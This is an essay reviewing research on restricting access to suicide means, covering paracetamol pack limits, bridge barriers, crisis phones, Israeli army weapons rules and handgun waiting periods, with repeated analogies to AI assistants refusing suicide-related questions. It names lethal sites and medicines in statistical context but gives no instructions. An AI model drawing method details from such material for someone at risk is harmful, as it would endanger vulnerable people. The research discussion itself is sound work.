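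*A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) includes an evaluation of the 1998 law limiting paracetamol pack sizes, which Keith Hawton's team also published in the BMJ that year. It uses quarterly figures for England and Wales from 1993 to 2009 on paracetamol deaths that coroners recorded as suicides or as of undetermined intent. After the law, there were on average 17 fewer deaths per quarter than the earlier trend predicted (95% confidence interval 9 to 25). Over eleven and a quarter years, that is 765 fewer deaths, a reduction of 43%, or 990 fewer if accidental deaths are included.

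These totals depend on an estimate of how many people would have died without the law. Deaths had been rising before it, so extending that trend produces a growing gap between predicted and actual deaths. When the researchers made the more cautious assumption that deaths would not have risen any further, the reduction was 36%. Registrations for liver transplants because of paracetamol fell by 61% using the main method, but the fall was not statistically significant using the cautious one. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a paper on Scottish hospitals, overstates the finding by crediting the law with a 61% fall in deaths as well.

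The result also depends on which date is treated as the start of the change. Manufacturers began selling the smaller packs in early 1998, about nine months before the law required them in September. When Gunnell and colleagues started the "after" period in January instead, the downward trend remained but the sudden step disappeared. A step that coincides with a law is usually the most persuasive part of this kind of study, because few other causes begin on the same day. Here, the step is only as persuasive as the case for starting in September rather than January.

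The study couldn't measure how many people turned to other methods. The 2021 review calculated an IRR of 0.60 for paracetamol and 0.98 for all other methods, but paracetamol accounted for only 149 of the 4,830 suicides in 1997. If a 40% reduction in those deaths had been fully offset by other methods, deaths by other methods would have risen by a little over 1%, which is within the confidence interval for the second ratio (0.94 to 1.02). The figures are therefore compatible with both no substitution and complete substitution. Complete substitution would have been obvious for gas, which caused half of all suicides in 1958.

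### Did the law cause the fall?

Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, had earlier raised a more basic doubt about whether the law reduced paracetamol deaths. They also found that these deaths dropped after the law, but they then divided the death rates for several other causes by the paracetamol rate and checked whether those ratios changed in 1999. If the law had lowered paracetamol deaths by more than the general trend, the ratios should have jumped.

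The ratio between paracetamol deaths and deaths from another common painkiller did not jump, and neither did the ratio for antidepressants, because deaths from all three had fallen in much the same way. The ratio did jump for suicides that involved no drugs, which had not fallen, and it jumped less for combination medicines that contain paracetamol. Morgan and colleagues thought a wider decline in fatal drug poisoning might explain the pattern, and said they had little evidence that the law had reduced deaths any further.

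Buckley and Gunnell (2007) replied in the same journal with *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*. Gunnell later led the programme that produced the estimate of 765, so he was not neutral, but the reply makes some good points. The law also limited packs of the other painkiller, so one would expect a matching fall in those deaths if it worked. Doctors had been changing which antidepressants they prescribed, which would have lowered fatal overdoses anyway. Coroners sometimes confused pure paracetamol with the combination medicines in their records. Finally, failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

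The point about the other painkiller is the most convincing, since it turns an apparent counterexample into modest support. The point about antidepressants is plausible, but Buckley and Gunnell did not test it. The longer study offers a little evidence on this. Deaths from other drugs fell by 25% after 1998, but without an abrupt drop, and adjusting for them barely changed the estimate for paracetamol. Morgan and colleagues argued that their study was large enough to detect quite a small divergence.

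Scotland had the same law and the same packs, and Buckley and Gunnell cite two studies there that found no change. Scotland has roughly a tenth of the population of England and Wales, so a modest effect would be harder to see, but its results can't be ignored. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* reports that, more than two decades after the law, Scottish hospitals had about 5,800 admissions a year for paracetamol poisoning, including accidental cases. Buckley and Gunnell concluded that the changes had been "far more modest than hoped", perhaps because shops did not enforce the limits. The law probably prevented some deaths in England and Wales, but the figure of 765 is more precise than the evidence supports.

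In another natural experiment, Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, reduced the maximum size of paracetamol packs sold in supermarkets and on open pharmacy shelves on 1 February 2025, and put the largest packs under pharmacists' control. About 50 Australians a year had been dying from paracetamol overdoses. In *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues (2026) say the changes are too recent for a full evaluation, and their own hospital data end in 2020. They expect smaller packs to make overdoses less severe, but not to stop people from harming themselves again. Of the 15,472 people admitted to New South Wales hospitals after intentional paracetamol poisoning, 22% were admitted for it again during the study.

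### Inconvenience or less at home

Limits on pack size are the closest match to an assistant's refusal, because a person can get around the limit by buying another pack, just as they can get around a refusal by asking another assistant. Any effect the limit has must therefore come from the extra effort of buying more or from people having less medicine at home when a crisis comes.

An assistant's refusal can reproduce only the first of these, because it doesn't reduce what the person already has or knows. If smaller packs work mainly by reducing the amount of medicine in the home, their effect is better evidence for helping people store medicines safely than for refusing to answer questions.

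The national death figures can't show whether the law worked by limiting what people could buy at once or by reducing what they had at home, because selling people less also leaves less at home. The timing of the decline is weak evidence too. A purchase limit takes effect immediately, whereas old stocks run down over months or years, but the sudden drop depends on which start date one chooses, and the gradual decline could have many other causes.

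Interviews give more direct evidence. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers in Gunnell and colleagues' programme interviewed 60 patients in Oxford who had taken larger overdoses of paracetamol. Just over half had used tablets that were already in the home, more than half had bought some specially, and some had done both. Ten had tried to buy more than the guidance allowed in one transaction, and four had succeeded. Nine said they knew about the limit and had got round it by making several purchases. When asked whether smaller packs would have stopped them, 52 of the 58 who answered said they would still have taken an overdose.

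That answer is evidence against inconvenience as a deterrent, but the sample was biased towards that answer because the researchers could interview only people whom the limit had failed to stop. They missed anyone who gave up after one shop or took too little to need hospital care. Patients may also be poor judges of what they would have done in a situation that never arose. Any study of assistants that recruited people after an attempt would have a similar gap, since it would miss those whom a refusal had stopped.

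More than half of the 60 had taken all the tablets they had, which suggests that the amount within reach limits the size of many overdoses. A south London study that the programme cites found that people who took smaller overdoses were more likely to have used what was already at home, while nearly half of those who took larger ones had bought the medicine for the purpose. This is consistent with household stocks mattering most to people who act on impulse, but it could also mean that people with a stronger intention to die are more willing to go out and buy medicine.

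At the Oxford hospital, non-fatal overdoses involving paracetamol did not become less common after the 1998 law. They averaged 567 a year before it and 602 a year from 1999 to 2009. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that people took smaller overdoses after the law. Reviews of the wider research report fewer admissions in most studies, so Oxford may not be typical. If it is, the law saved lives largely by making overdoses less dangerous, and did little to stop people from taking them. An assistant that withholds an answer has no obvious way to make a suicide attempt less dangerous.

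From 2001, Irish shops had to sell smaller packs than British shops and only one per transaction. The programme compared 4,858 overdoses at hospitals in three English centres with 3,509 in Ireland and found no significant difference in the typical amount taken, though the Irish patients had used about a quarter more packs. In both countries the amounts clustered at the pack limits and at multiples of them, so pack size clearly influenced what people took, but many had used more than one pack. The researchers had no sales figures and could not tell whether the Irish patients had made extra purchases or already had more packs at home.

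Two periods when manufacturers recalled paracetamol from sale in Australia come closest to separating the effect of blocking purchases from that of removing household supplies. People could hardly buy the drug, but they kept what they already had at home. *Paracetamol recall* compared calls to a national poisons centre during the recalls with calls in the same periods of the previous three years. Calls about deliberate self-poisoning with paracetamol did not fall significantly, although there was a hint of a drop in the first period. Calls about another common painkiller rose by 86%. Blocking purchases for a short time therefore seems to have had little effect while household supplies remained, and some people may have used a substitute that was easier to buy. Most of the calls would not have involved a death, so the study can't show how the recalls affected suicide.

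Labels further complicate the evidence because manufacturers changed them at about the same time as the packs, according to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*. The Oxford interviews suggest that printed warnings prevented few overdoses. Of the 29 patients who had noticed a warning, 23 said it made no difference and six said it had strengthened their decision, in some cases by confirming that an overdose could kill. An assistant that explains its refusal by stressing the danger could also strengthen a person's decision.

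Together, these studies give more support to smaller household stocks than to inconvenience at the shop. They don't rule out that inconvenience deterred some people at the first obstacle, because none of the studies could count those people.

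## Bridge barriers and the search for displacement

Bridge barriers let researchers test whether people go elsewhere when the place they had in mind is closed, which replacing a country's gas supply did not. In 2013 the best available evidence suggested that some people did. The newest review finds no clear sign of displacement, although its figures are consistent with more of it than its conclusion suggests.

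### Two meta-analyses

*The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) pooled nine studies of barriers and safety nets. Deaths fell by 86% at the protected sites (95% confidence interval 79% to 91%) and rose by 44% at nearby sites (15% to 81%). Across the cities studied, suicides by the same method fell by 28% (13% to 40%).

The 44% rise elsewhere left much of the benefit intact because it and the 86% fall at the bridges apply to different numbers of deaths. In an invented city with 100 such deaths a year, 55 of them at a bridge it is about to fence, an 86% fall at the bridge would mean about 47 fewer deaths. A 44% rise among the other 45 would mean about 20 more, leaving the city with about 27 fewer. On these figures, about two-fifths of the people kept from the bridge died elsewhere by the same method. That fraction is only a rough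 guide, because I chose the split to match the pooled results.

Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, had more studies to work with. They found 17, all from high-income countries and mostly about bridges, and pooled 16 of them. For barriers and similar measures used alone, they report these incidence rate ratios:

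| Deaths counted | IRR (95% confidence interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| At the protected site | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.21) | 91% fewer |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 (0.72 to 1.38) | No clear change |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 (0.76 to 1.29) | No clear change |
| At sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58) | Possibly more |
| By the same method, at any site | 0.77 (0.65 to 0.92) | 23% fewer |
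| By other methods | 1.04 (0.90 to 1.22) | No clear change |
| All suicides | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) | No clear change |

"Nearby" means within 10 km or described as close. The second ratio is not well above 1, as we would expect if people who found one bridge fenced had gone to the next. But its interval includes a rise of more than a third, and only six studies supplied data for this ratio.

The ratio of 1.19 is the weakest point in the case against displacement. It is compatible with anything from a 10% fall to a 58% rise. Before the barriers, the studies recorded 1,197 deaths at sites in this group and 645 at the protected sites, so a real increase of 19% could offset a good part of the reduction in deaths at the protected sites. Too and colleagues conclude that the displacement argument is "likely to be false", but their results for similar sites support that conclusion better than this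 result does.

The ratio for the same method at any site is more useful, because it counts both the deaths prevented at the bridge and any that moved to other sites. A fall of 23% would be hard to explain if nearly everyone had gone to another site. The fall could still include people who changed method, so the last two rows also matter.

Too and colleagues judged 14 of the 16 studies to have a moderate risk of bias and two a low risk. The usual problems were that researchers ignored the time it took to build the barrier, or did not adjust for population growth or existing trends. These faults can bias the results in either direction. A growing population produces more deaths everywhere, which can look like displacement, while a falling suicide rate can hide it. The pooled ratios have the same problem because too few studies included the figures needed to correct them.

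Some evidence also suggested that the result for protected sites was inflated. Small studies tended to report unusually large effects, and when the reviewers accounted for population in the four studies that allowed it, the ratio rose from 0.09 to 0.18, which is still a fall of 82%. Cities may also build barriers after a few especially bad years, and deaths would then have dropped somewhat anyway, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop of four-fifths or more.

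Auckland provides unusually direct evidence that barriers reduce suicides at the bridges where they are installed, because the city removed one and later replaced it. Cox and colleagues (2013), in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, report that deaths at the bridge rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a year after the removal, and that none occurred in the years studied after a better barrier went up in 2003. Auckland's total number of suicides by jumping did not change. This might mean that people went to other sites, but a difference of two or three deaths a year is also easy to miss in a city's total.

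Bennewith, Nowers and Gunnell (2007) found that deaths at a bridge in Bristol halved after barriers went up, from 8.2 to 4.0 a year. Men accounted for 90% of those deaths, and the researchers saw no evidence that deaths among men rose at other sites in the area.

Barriers do not always reduce deaths. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* (2024) covers four bridges in three countries. Deaths fell by 63% at one bridge and 74% at another, while the estimates for the other two showed increases that were not statistically significant. Torok, Passioura and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatial Analysis of Suicide Displacement at a High-Risk Cliff-Based Location*, found no persuasive evidence of displacement from an Australian cliff site, but deaths at the site had not fallen significantly either. As they point out, one would not expect to detect people moving elsewhere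 unless fewer were dying at the original site. A company that wanted to study displacement from its assistant would likewise first have to show that its refusals kept people from getting what they asked for.

The newest large project is in San Francisco, where workers finished installing nets on a bridge in January 2024. According to BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping* (2025), deaths there fell from 2.48 a month before the work began to 0.67 a month in the first year after it ended. Rodríguez (2026) reported for ABC7 News that there were four deaths in 2025, compared with an earlier average of 30 a year. The first-year study could not examine other sites or other methods, so these numbers are relevant to the 0.09 in the table but not to the rows below it.

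### Toronto

Much of the 44% rise in the 2013 review came from Toronto, which built a barrier between April 2002 and June 2003 on a bridge where about nine people a year had been dying by suicide. In 2010 the psychiatrists Mark Sinyor and Anthony Levitt compared the nine years before construction with the four years after it. There were no suicides at the bridge in those four years, but suicides at other bridges rose significantly, and the city's total for the method was almost unchanged.

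Sinyor and Levitt suggested that the bridge might not have been uniquely attractive, and that a barrier may not lower the total when comparable bridges are nearby. In an accompanying editorial, quoted in a University of Bristol summary, David Gunnell and Matthew Miller took the study as a reminder that means restriction "may not work everywhere". They still thought that where it did work, it might save more lives than other strategies.

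Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues (2017), in *Did the suicide barrier work after all?*, went back to the coroner's records with 11 years of data on each side of the barrier. The rise at other bridges had gone:

| Suicides per year in Toronto | 2010 study: before | 2010 study: after | 2017 study: before | 2017 study: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the bridge | 9.3 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| At other bridges | 8.7 | 14.2 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
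| By the same method, at any site | 56.4 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 51.3 |

The 2017 figures are adjusted for population growth. At the most comparable bridge nearby, deaths rose while the barrier was being built and for two years afterwards, then returned to their earlier level. Deaths across all Toronto's bridges fell by 47%, with no increase at the others to offset the reduction at the bridge with the barrier.

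The 10% fall in the last row narrowly missed statistical significance, and suicides by other methods fell by 16% over the same years. If deaths at the unprotected sites had followed that wider decline, the total for the method would have dropped by nearly 30%. It fell much less because deaths at sites other than bridges rose from 38.1 to 41.2 a year. Some of the people whom the barrier stopped may have gone to those sites, or the rise may have been unrelated to the barrier. The 2017 study suggests that displacement to other bridges was unlikely in the long run, but it doesn't establish whether people went to other kinds of site.

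A third study, published in 2024, used an interrupted time series covering 1998 to 2020. According to the psychiatrist David Gratzer's summary in *From the Editor*, bridge deaths dropped by 49% immediately after the barrier was installed and did not rebound. Suicides by other methods showed no statistically significant change (incidence rate ratio 1.04). Sinyor's team estimated that the barrier had saved 150 lives.

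That estimate is close to nine deaths a year for 17 years, so it appears to count nearly everyone who would have died at the bridge as saved. The 1.04 cannot confirm this. Before the barrier, Toronto had about 230 non-bridge suicides a year. If all nine people had died in one of those ways instead, that number would have risen by about 4%, which matches the 1.04. But the 1.04 is just as compatible with nobody switching. I would put more weight on the lasting fall in bridge deaths, which is large and has now been recorded over nearly two decades, than on any count of lives saved.

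### Newspaper coverage of the barrier

Sinyor and colleagues suspected that press coverage explained why deaths at other bridges rose and then fell back. They found 207 articles about suicide at the bridge in 11 large newspapers, magazines and news sites from 1998 to 2003, when the city was debating and building the barrier. Nearly half mentioned the barrier's cost. About a quarter were negative about it, and some of those argued that people would find another way to die.

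Because deaths can cause coverage as well as follow it, the researchers then compared the number of articles in one year with the number of deaths in the next. Each additional article about suicide at the bridge was associated with 1.1% more bridge deaths the following year. More articles were also associated with fewer deaths at sites other than bridges, and there was no significant link with total deaths by that method or with all suicides, so coverage may have affected where people died more than how many died.

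Sinyor and colleagues concluded that speculative, sceptical reporting had probably hidden the barrier's benefit in the early years. Their results only partly support this. Articles about the bridge in general predicted more bridge deaths and articles about the cost barely did, but articles that criticised the barrier did not. The researchers also ran many comparisons on yearly figures from a single city, which makes a few chance findings likely. Coverage is a reasonable explanation for the temporary rise, but ordinary variation in small numbers could also account for some of it.

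The longer record also changed the international findings. Too and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the 2013 one mainly to the early Toronto study, which later data superseded. Someone judging the barrier after four years would have concluded that it only shifted deaths elsewhere. An early evaluation of a new rule for AI assistants could mislead in the same way, especially if the rule had itself been in the news.

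### Why total suicides did not visibly fall

Opponents of barriers can point to the last row of the 2025 results, where the ratio for all suicides is 0.97 and the interval includes 1. But these studies had almost no chance of detecting a fall in the total. Too and colleagues note that the method used at the protected site may account for only about 5% of suicides. If deaths by that method fall by 23% and nobody switches, the total falls by

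0.05 × 0.23 = 0.0115, or about 1.2%.

The confidence interval for all suicides runs from a 17% fall to a 14% rise, so a change of 1.2% is far too small to detect.

By a rough calculation, researchers comparing two periods of equal length would need nearly 60,000 suicides in each to have even odds of finding a statistically significant fall of 1.2%, assuming the number otherwise varies only by chance. The Australian state of Victoria recorded 11,903 suicides over 20 years, so a study there would need about a century of records from before the barrier and another century from after it. The suicide rate would change for many other reasons in that time.

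In *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023) studied a barrier on a Melbourne bridge where about 40% of Victoria's suicides by jumping had occurred. No one died there after the barrier was completed in 2011. Statewide, suicides by jumping were 65% below what the earlier trend predicted, with no sign of displacement to other sites. The overall suicide rate showed no clear change (ratio 1.01, interval 0.93 to 1.11), but jumping had made up only 4.6% of all suicides, so a 65% fall would have lowered the total by just 3%.

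The 65% depends heavily on the trend line. Preventing every death at a site that accounts for 40% of deaths can lower the total by only 40%, so the rest of the reduction had to come from other places. At sites other than bridges, deaths rose from 93 in the 110 months before the work to 143 in the 105 months after it. This does not count as an increase in the model because the projected rise was even steeper. Dwyer and colleagues assumed that the trend would have continued at the same rate, and had too few deaths to test that assumption. A simpler measure, which needs no projection, is the method's share of all suicides. It fell from 4.6% to 3.6%, or by about a fifth, which is much closer to the pooled figure of 23%.

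The flat totals are therefore not evidence against barriers, but the ratio of 1.04 for other methods doesn't prove that nobody switches. If everyone had switched, other methods would have risen by only about 1.2% in the same example, and the studies would also have missed that. The barrier research supports the claims that deaths at a well-protected site fall steeply and that deaths by the same method probably fall too. The claim that most people stopped by a barrier went on living needs other evidence, such as the national fall in suicides after Britain switched to less toxic gas.

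This problem would be worse in any trial of an assistant's refusals. Only some suicidal people ask an assistant for practical help, only some of those would be refused, and only some of those refused would act differently as a result. If a company changed its rules and a country's suicide rate stayed the same, the company would have learned almost nothing about whether the change helped.

### Signs, telephones and patrols

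Some measures leave a site open and are meant to put the person in contact with someone. Signs give a helpline number, crisis telephones connect to a counsellor, and staff or police watch for people who seem to be in trouble. Pirkis, Too and colleagues (2015), in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, analysed these separately from barriers, using 18 studies. After they removed one outlier, the IRR at the sites was 0.49 (0.29 to 0.83) for measures that encourage people to seek help and 0.53 (0.31 to 0.89) for those that make it more likely that someone will step in, compared with 0.09 for barriers.

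The evidence that signs can halve the deaths at a site is thin. Cities often introduce several measures together, so it is hard to tell which one worked. For signs and telephones alone the ratio was 0.39 (0.19 to 0.80), and no study had tested patrols or surveillance alone. A decade later, Too and colleagues looked for studies that had also counted deaths at other sites. They found only one of help-seeking measures alone, which is too little to tell whether signs move deaths elsewhere. It was an English project from 2005 that put a helpline's details on signs in rural places.

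Counting the people such measures visibly help can give a misleading picture of their effect, as a bridge in Florida shows. The operator installed six crisis telephones with signs in July 1999. Stack (2015), in *Crisis Phones*, found that 27 suicidal people used them in the first decade and that the phones were credited with preventing 26 deaths. Yet suicides at the bridge rose from 48 in the 13 years before the phones to 106 in the 13 years after. Stack suggested that publicity, including a controversial blog about suicides at the bridge, had drawn more people there.

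Both findings can be true. The phones may have saved nearly everyone who picked one up, while more people came to the bridge and never used them. Without a comparison site, we can't know how many people would have died without the phones, and the study doesn't show that the phones made things worse. A company's count of users who tap a helpline link is similar to the figure of 26. It is useful, but it leaves out everyone who ignored the link.

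*Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2024) examined a South Korean bridge whose operator first installed a video system to detect people at risk and later added a barrier. With the video system, the rate of timely interventions more than doubled (IRR 2.40, 1.65 to 3.47), but deaths did not change significantly (IRR 1.23, 0.59 to 2.56). Deaths fell after the barrier went up. The study included only 35 deaths, so the video system might have prevented some without producing a statistically detectable change.

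The Golden Gate Bridge had signs about crisis counselling for many years before the nets were installed, and around 30 people a year still died there. The number might have been higher without the signs, but the nets brought it down. The 2015 review also found barriers more effective than signs. A crisis message from an assistant is more like a sign than a net, because the user can read it and carry on.

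### A site's reputation and an assistant's

Too and colleagues offer two explanations for why fencing one bridge can prevent deaths even when a city has dozens of others. People may choose a site because they know that others have died there, and may not think of less well-known places as alternatives. Or the site may have a personal meaning that other places lack.

The distances people travel support both ideas. In Victoria, people who died at the Melbourne bridge had typically lived 14.9 km away, compared with 3.1 km for other bridges, so many had probably passed a closer one. After the barrier went up, there was no clear change in how far people travelled to other places, and Dwyer and colleagues infer that no new site had taken on the bridge's attraction. They also suggest that closing a notorious site may lead people to talk less about the method, so that it comes to mind less readily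 across the state. Their data are consistent with this but can't test it. In the 2024 Toronto study, Sinyor's team goes further and proposes treating such sites as distinct methods, with their own "sway and associated mental imagery".

If a bridge's reputation keeps people from going elsewhere, the bridge studies apply poorly to a refused question. Almost everyone who uses an assistant knows that search engines and other assistants exist, and a factual answer is equally useful to them from any source. The girl in the North Carolina lawsuit against Google may be an example. No published study seems to have followed users from one assistant to another after a refusal, so the rate of displacement is unknown.

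Some users have a reason to stay with one assistant. A person who has confided in it for months may not want to explain everything again to another, and OpenAI estimates that a small group of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This might limit displacement for requests that draw on that history. A farewell letter that refers to weeks of conversation, for example, would be hard to get elsewhere in the same form. But a question about medicines needs no history, so the person could look up the answer in another tab and come back to the conversation.

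An assistant could also become known for answering questions about suicide methods that others refuse, much as some bridges become known as suicide sites. That reputation might attract people who would not otherwise have searched for the information. Restricting that assistant might then prevent more harm than we would expect from its share of users. This is speculation, but it gives companies and journalists a reason to be careful about publicising which assistant failed and how.

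Companies cannot easily measure displacement. Their records show that a user left after a refusal, but not whether that person opened a rival product, called a friend or went to bed. Counting an assistant's refusals, like counting deaths only at the bridge with a barrier, misses what people do elsewhere. Researchers would need to follow consenting users across several products and ask what they did next as well as where they searched.

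## Why delay and distance save lives

Barrier studies count deaths, so they don't show what happened to the people who did not die. Researchers usually attribute their survival to two things. An intense wish to die is often brief, and while it lasts, a person tends to have a particular method in mind and does not readily turn to another. If that method is unavailable or takes longer to reach, the wish may pass or someone may step in first. The evidence that crises are brief is better than the evidence that people stay with one method, but it is weaker than people who cite it tend to assume.

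### Minutes from decision to attempt

In 2001 Thomas Simon and colleagues published interviews with 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston who had survived very dangerous suicide attempts. About a quarter said they had acted less than five minutes after deciding to, and about seven in ten said an hour or less. *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) reports on 82 patients approached at a psychiatric hospital within three days of an attempt. Nearly half said they had made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that episode. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, reports a median of 30 minutes among patients in India, with the middle half of answers ranging from five minutes to two hours.

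These intervals measure how quickly people went from thinking about suicide, or deciding on it, to acting. A person can decide in five minutes and still want to die for a week, so the intervals don't show how long the wish to die would have lasted if something had delayed them. The argument for delay depends on that duration.

The answers may also be inaccurate. Memory of a crisis is unreliable, and a patient who wants to go home has a reason to describe the attempt as a passing impulse. Nobody can interview the people who died, who may have planned for longer. In the 2009 study, patients who took longer to act had higher suicidal intent, so leaving out those who died probably makes people seem to act sooner than they do.

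Researchers also measure the time before an attempt from different starting points, so the same person could be recorded as having taken five minutes under one definition and five weeks under another. Simon's team measured from the decision, and Deisenhammer's from the first thought in the current episode. Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015), in *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, grouped 2,274 Japanese patients by when their suicidal thoughts had developed. A later Japanese study of patients with schizophrenia, *Association between the onset timing of suicidal ideation and the means*, used six categories, from the day of the attempt to more than a month before it.

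Some psychologists think "impulsive" is the wrong word here. In 2014 Michael Anestis and colleagues pooled studies of impulsivity as a personality trait and found it only weakly linked to suicidal behaviour. They argued that people rarely attempt suicide without having thought about it beforehand. Deisenhammer and colleagues found no association between how impulsive patients were and how quickly they had acted.

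This criticism weakens a common way of stating the argument more than the argument itself. A delay can help someone who has thought about suicide for years if their readiness to act rises and falls. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (2026) suggests how that might feel. Twelve of its 15 participants described a sudden decision, made without settling their doubts. One recalled less than an hour between deciding and setting out, during which the doubts had subsided but were not resolved.

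The most direct measurements of how long such states last come from repeated phone surveys. In 2023 Daniel Coppersmith and colleagues used them to follow adults with recent suicidal thoughts over several weeks, and estimated that periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Surveying people repeatedly avoids most of the errors that come from asking them to recall past states. But the surveys measure thoughts, and the hours before an attempt may be different. Some people could also stay in danger for days, even if the average is a few hours.

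### Is there a preferred method?

Much of the evidence that people have a preferred method is indirect. Researchers see that few people switch when a method becomes unavailable and infer that those people preferred it. Using that preference to explain why few people switch is then partly circular. People might also not switch because the alternatives take effort, frighten them or do not come to mind.

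Two participants in the Iranian interviews said that something within sight had played a part in their sudden decision. What was at hand may have shaped their choice of method, and in a different room they might have chosen another method or none. This is an argument for distance even when people have no fixed preference for a method.

The National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005) treats substitution as the central uncertainty about restricting guns. Whether someone switches to another method depends on how strongly they prefer the first one compared with how easy the next would be, so the same person might switch in one setting and not in another.

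### People whom someone stopped

In 1978, the psychologist Richard Seiden published the best-known follow-up of people who were stopped from attempting suicide. He traced 515 people whom police or others had stopped at a San Francisco bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is strong evidence against the belief that a person who is stopped will inevitably find another way.

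Outcomes among people whom someone stopped from attempting suicide are weaker evidence about barriers or delays. Some of those people presumably got treatment or a relative's attention as a result, which a fence does not provide. People who hesitate long enough for a police officer to reach them may also be less certain that they want to die than people who do not. Without a comparison group that met only an obstacle, researchers cannot separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the help.

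Surviving one crisis does not end the danger. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, which followed people for 37 years after they had poisoned themselves, found that suicides continued throughout that period. It mentions a common estimate that 10% to 15% of people who attempt suicide eventually die by it. Both that estimate and Seiden's figures imply that a large majority do not, but people who have attempted suicide remain at far higher risk than the general population. The risk is highest in the first months and years, so keeping a dangerous item out of the house for a few months would cover much more of the high-risk period than a ten-minute pause.

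### People who plan over weeks

About a quarter of the patients in Kattimani and colleagues' study had taken more than two hours. They were more likely than the others to have a mood disorder and to have seen a health professional recently, and less likely to have been intoxicated. Some people take much longer. *A Date With Death* discusses patients who set a future date for suicide, often an anniversary, or make it conditional on an event.

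A short delay does little for someone who plans to attempt suicide in three weeks. They can outlast a handgun waiting period, buy a second packet of pills or ask an AI assistant the same question again tomorrow. People who put a will in order, write several letters and find a home for the dog before an attempt are likely to be planners. The argument that suicidal crises are brief therefore applies less well to requests for help with these preparations than to a sudden late-night question about something in the house.

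Planning leaves more time for other people to notice and for treatment to work. The patients in India who took longest to act had often already been in contact with care. People who plan can also have doubts until the end, so distance might still help them on the day. But the obstacle has to be in place weeks later and be something they cannot calmly arrange to get around in the meantime.

### Israeli soldiers on weekend leave

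Young Israelis doing compulsory military service used to take their rifles home at weekends. In 2006 the army required many of them to leave the weapons on base. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF takes on problem of suicides* reports that commanders wanted to prevent theft as well as suicide. The soldiers still had access to weapons during the week, so the change put distance between them and their rifles only at weekends.

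Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues (2010) found in *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy* that the army's suicide rate fell by 40%. According to the summary in Means Matter's *Other Lethal Means Reduction Studies Bibliography*, they compared 2003–2005, when about 90% of suicides involved firearms, with 2007–2008. Most of the fall was in weekend firearm suicides, and the weekday rate did not change significantly.

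The weekday figures make this more persuasive than an ordinary before-and-after comparison. Weekday suicides should have risen if soldiers had postponed their deaths until they were back on base, and fallen if better morale or mental health care had caused the drop. But the numbers are small. A 40% fall in an army with a few dozen suicides a year is about ten deaths, and a modest change on weekdays would be easy to miss.

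The weapons rule was also part of a larger programme. The army trained commanders to spot warning signs, placed mental health officers in units and tried to reduce the stigma of asking for help. *An effective suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Forces* (Shelef, Tatsa-Laur and colleagues, 2016) compared 766,107 conscripts who enlisted before the programme with 405,252 who enlisted after it began. The suicide rate among men fell from 35.6 to 16.0 per 100,000 person-years, and their risk at any point in their service was 56% lower (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.56).

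The lowest rates came in 2009–2012, several years after soldiers began leaving their rifles behind. That suggests the other measures contributed, or that something else was improving. In an interview for Think Global Health's *How heavily armed country cut gun suicide*, Eyal Fruchter, one of the study's researchers, credits the weapons rule alone with a fall of about 30%. That seems a more reasonable estimate of the rule's effect than the full 56%, although no comparison isolates it.

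The army later told troops to carry their weapons home again as a defence against attacks. Gross criticised this in *Rather than save lives, arming off duty soldiers could bring greater risk* for undoing the army's best protection against suicide. *IDF acknowledges rise in suicide cases* (Yasur Beit-Or, 2025) reports 21 suicides in 2024 and 16 in 2025 by early August. These numbers are weak evidence about the weapons policy because the war in Gaza had changed so much else about soldiers' lives.

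The same rule would do much less in the United States, because an institution can restrict only what it controls, and the US Army does not control the guns its soldiers own. *Association of Firearm Ownership, Use, Accessibility, and Storage Practices With Suicide Risk* examined the deaths of American soldiers, including 61 by firearm. In 58 of those 61 cases, the weapon was not army issue.

### Handgun waiting periods

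A waiting period comes close to testing delay alone, because the buyer can still have the gun, typically two to seven days later. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used every change to these laws in US states from 1970 to 2014. It compared the change in deaths within states that adopted a waiting period with the change over the same years in states that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of anything that affected the whole country at once.

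Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, or 22 to 35 a year in an average state, when buyers had to wait to get a gun. From February 1994 to November 1998, the federal Brady Act imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not chosen one, and gun suicides there fell by 6%. The Brady Act result is useful evidence because those states did not adopt the wait in response to their own suicide rates.

The method assumes that suicide in both groups of states would otherwise have changed in parallel. To test this, Luca and colleagues let each state have its own long-run trend, and the benefit largely disappeared. With their full set of controls, covering 1977 to 2014, the results were:

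| Deaths counted | Without state trends | With state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Gun suicides | 7% fewer | 1% fewer, not significant |
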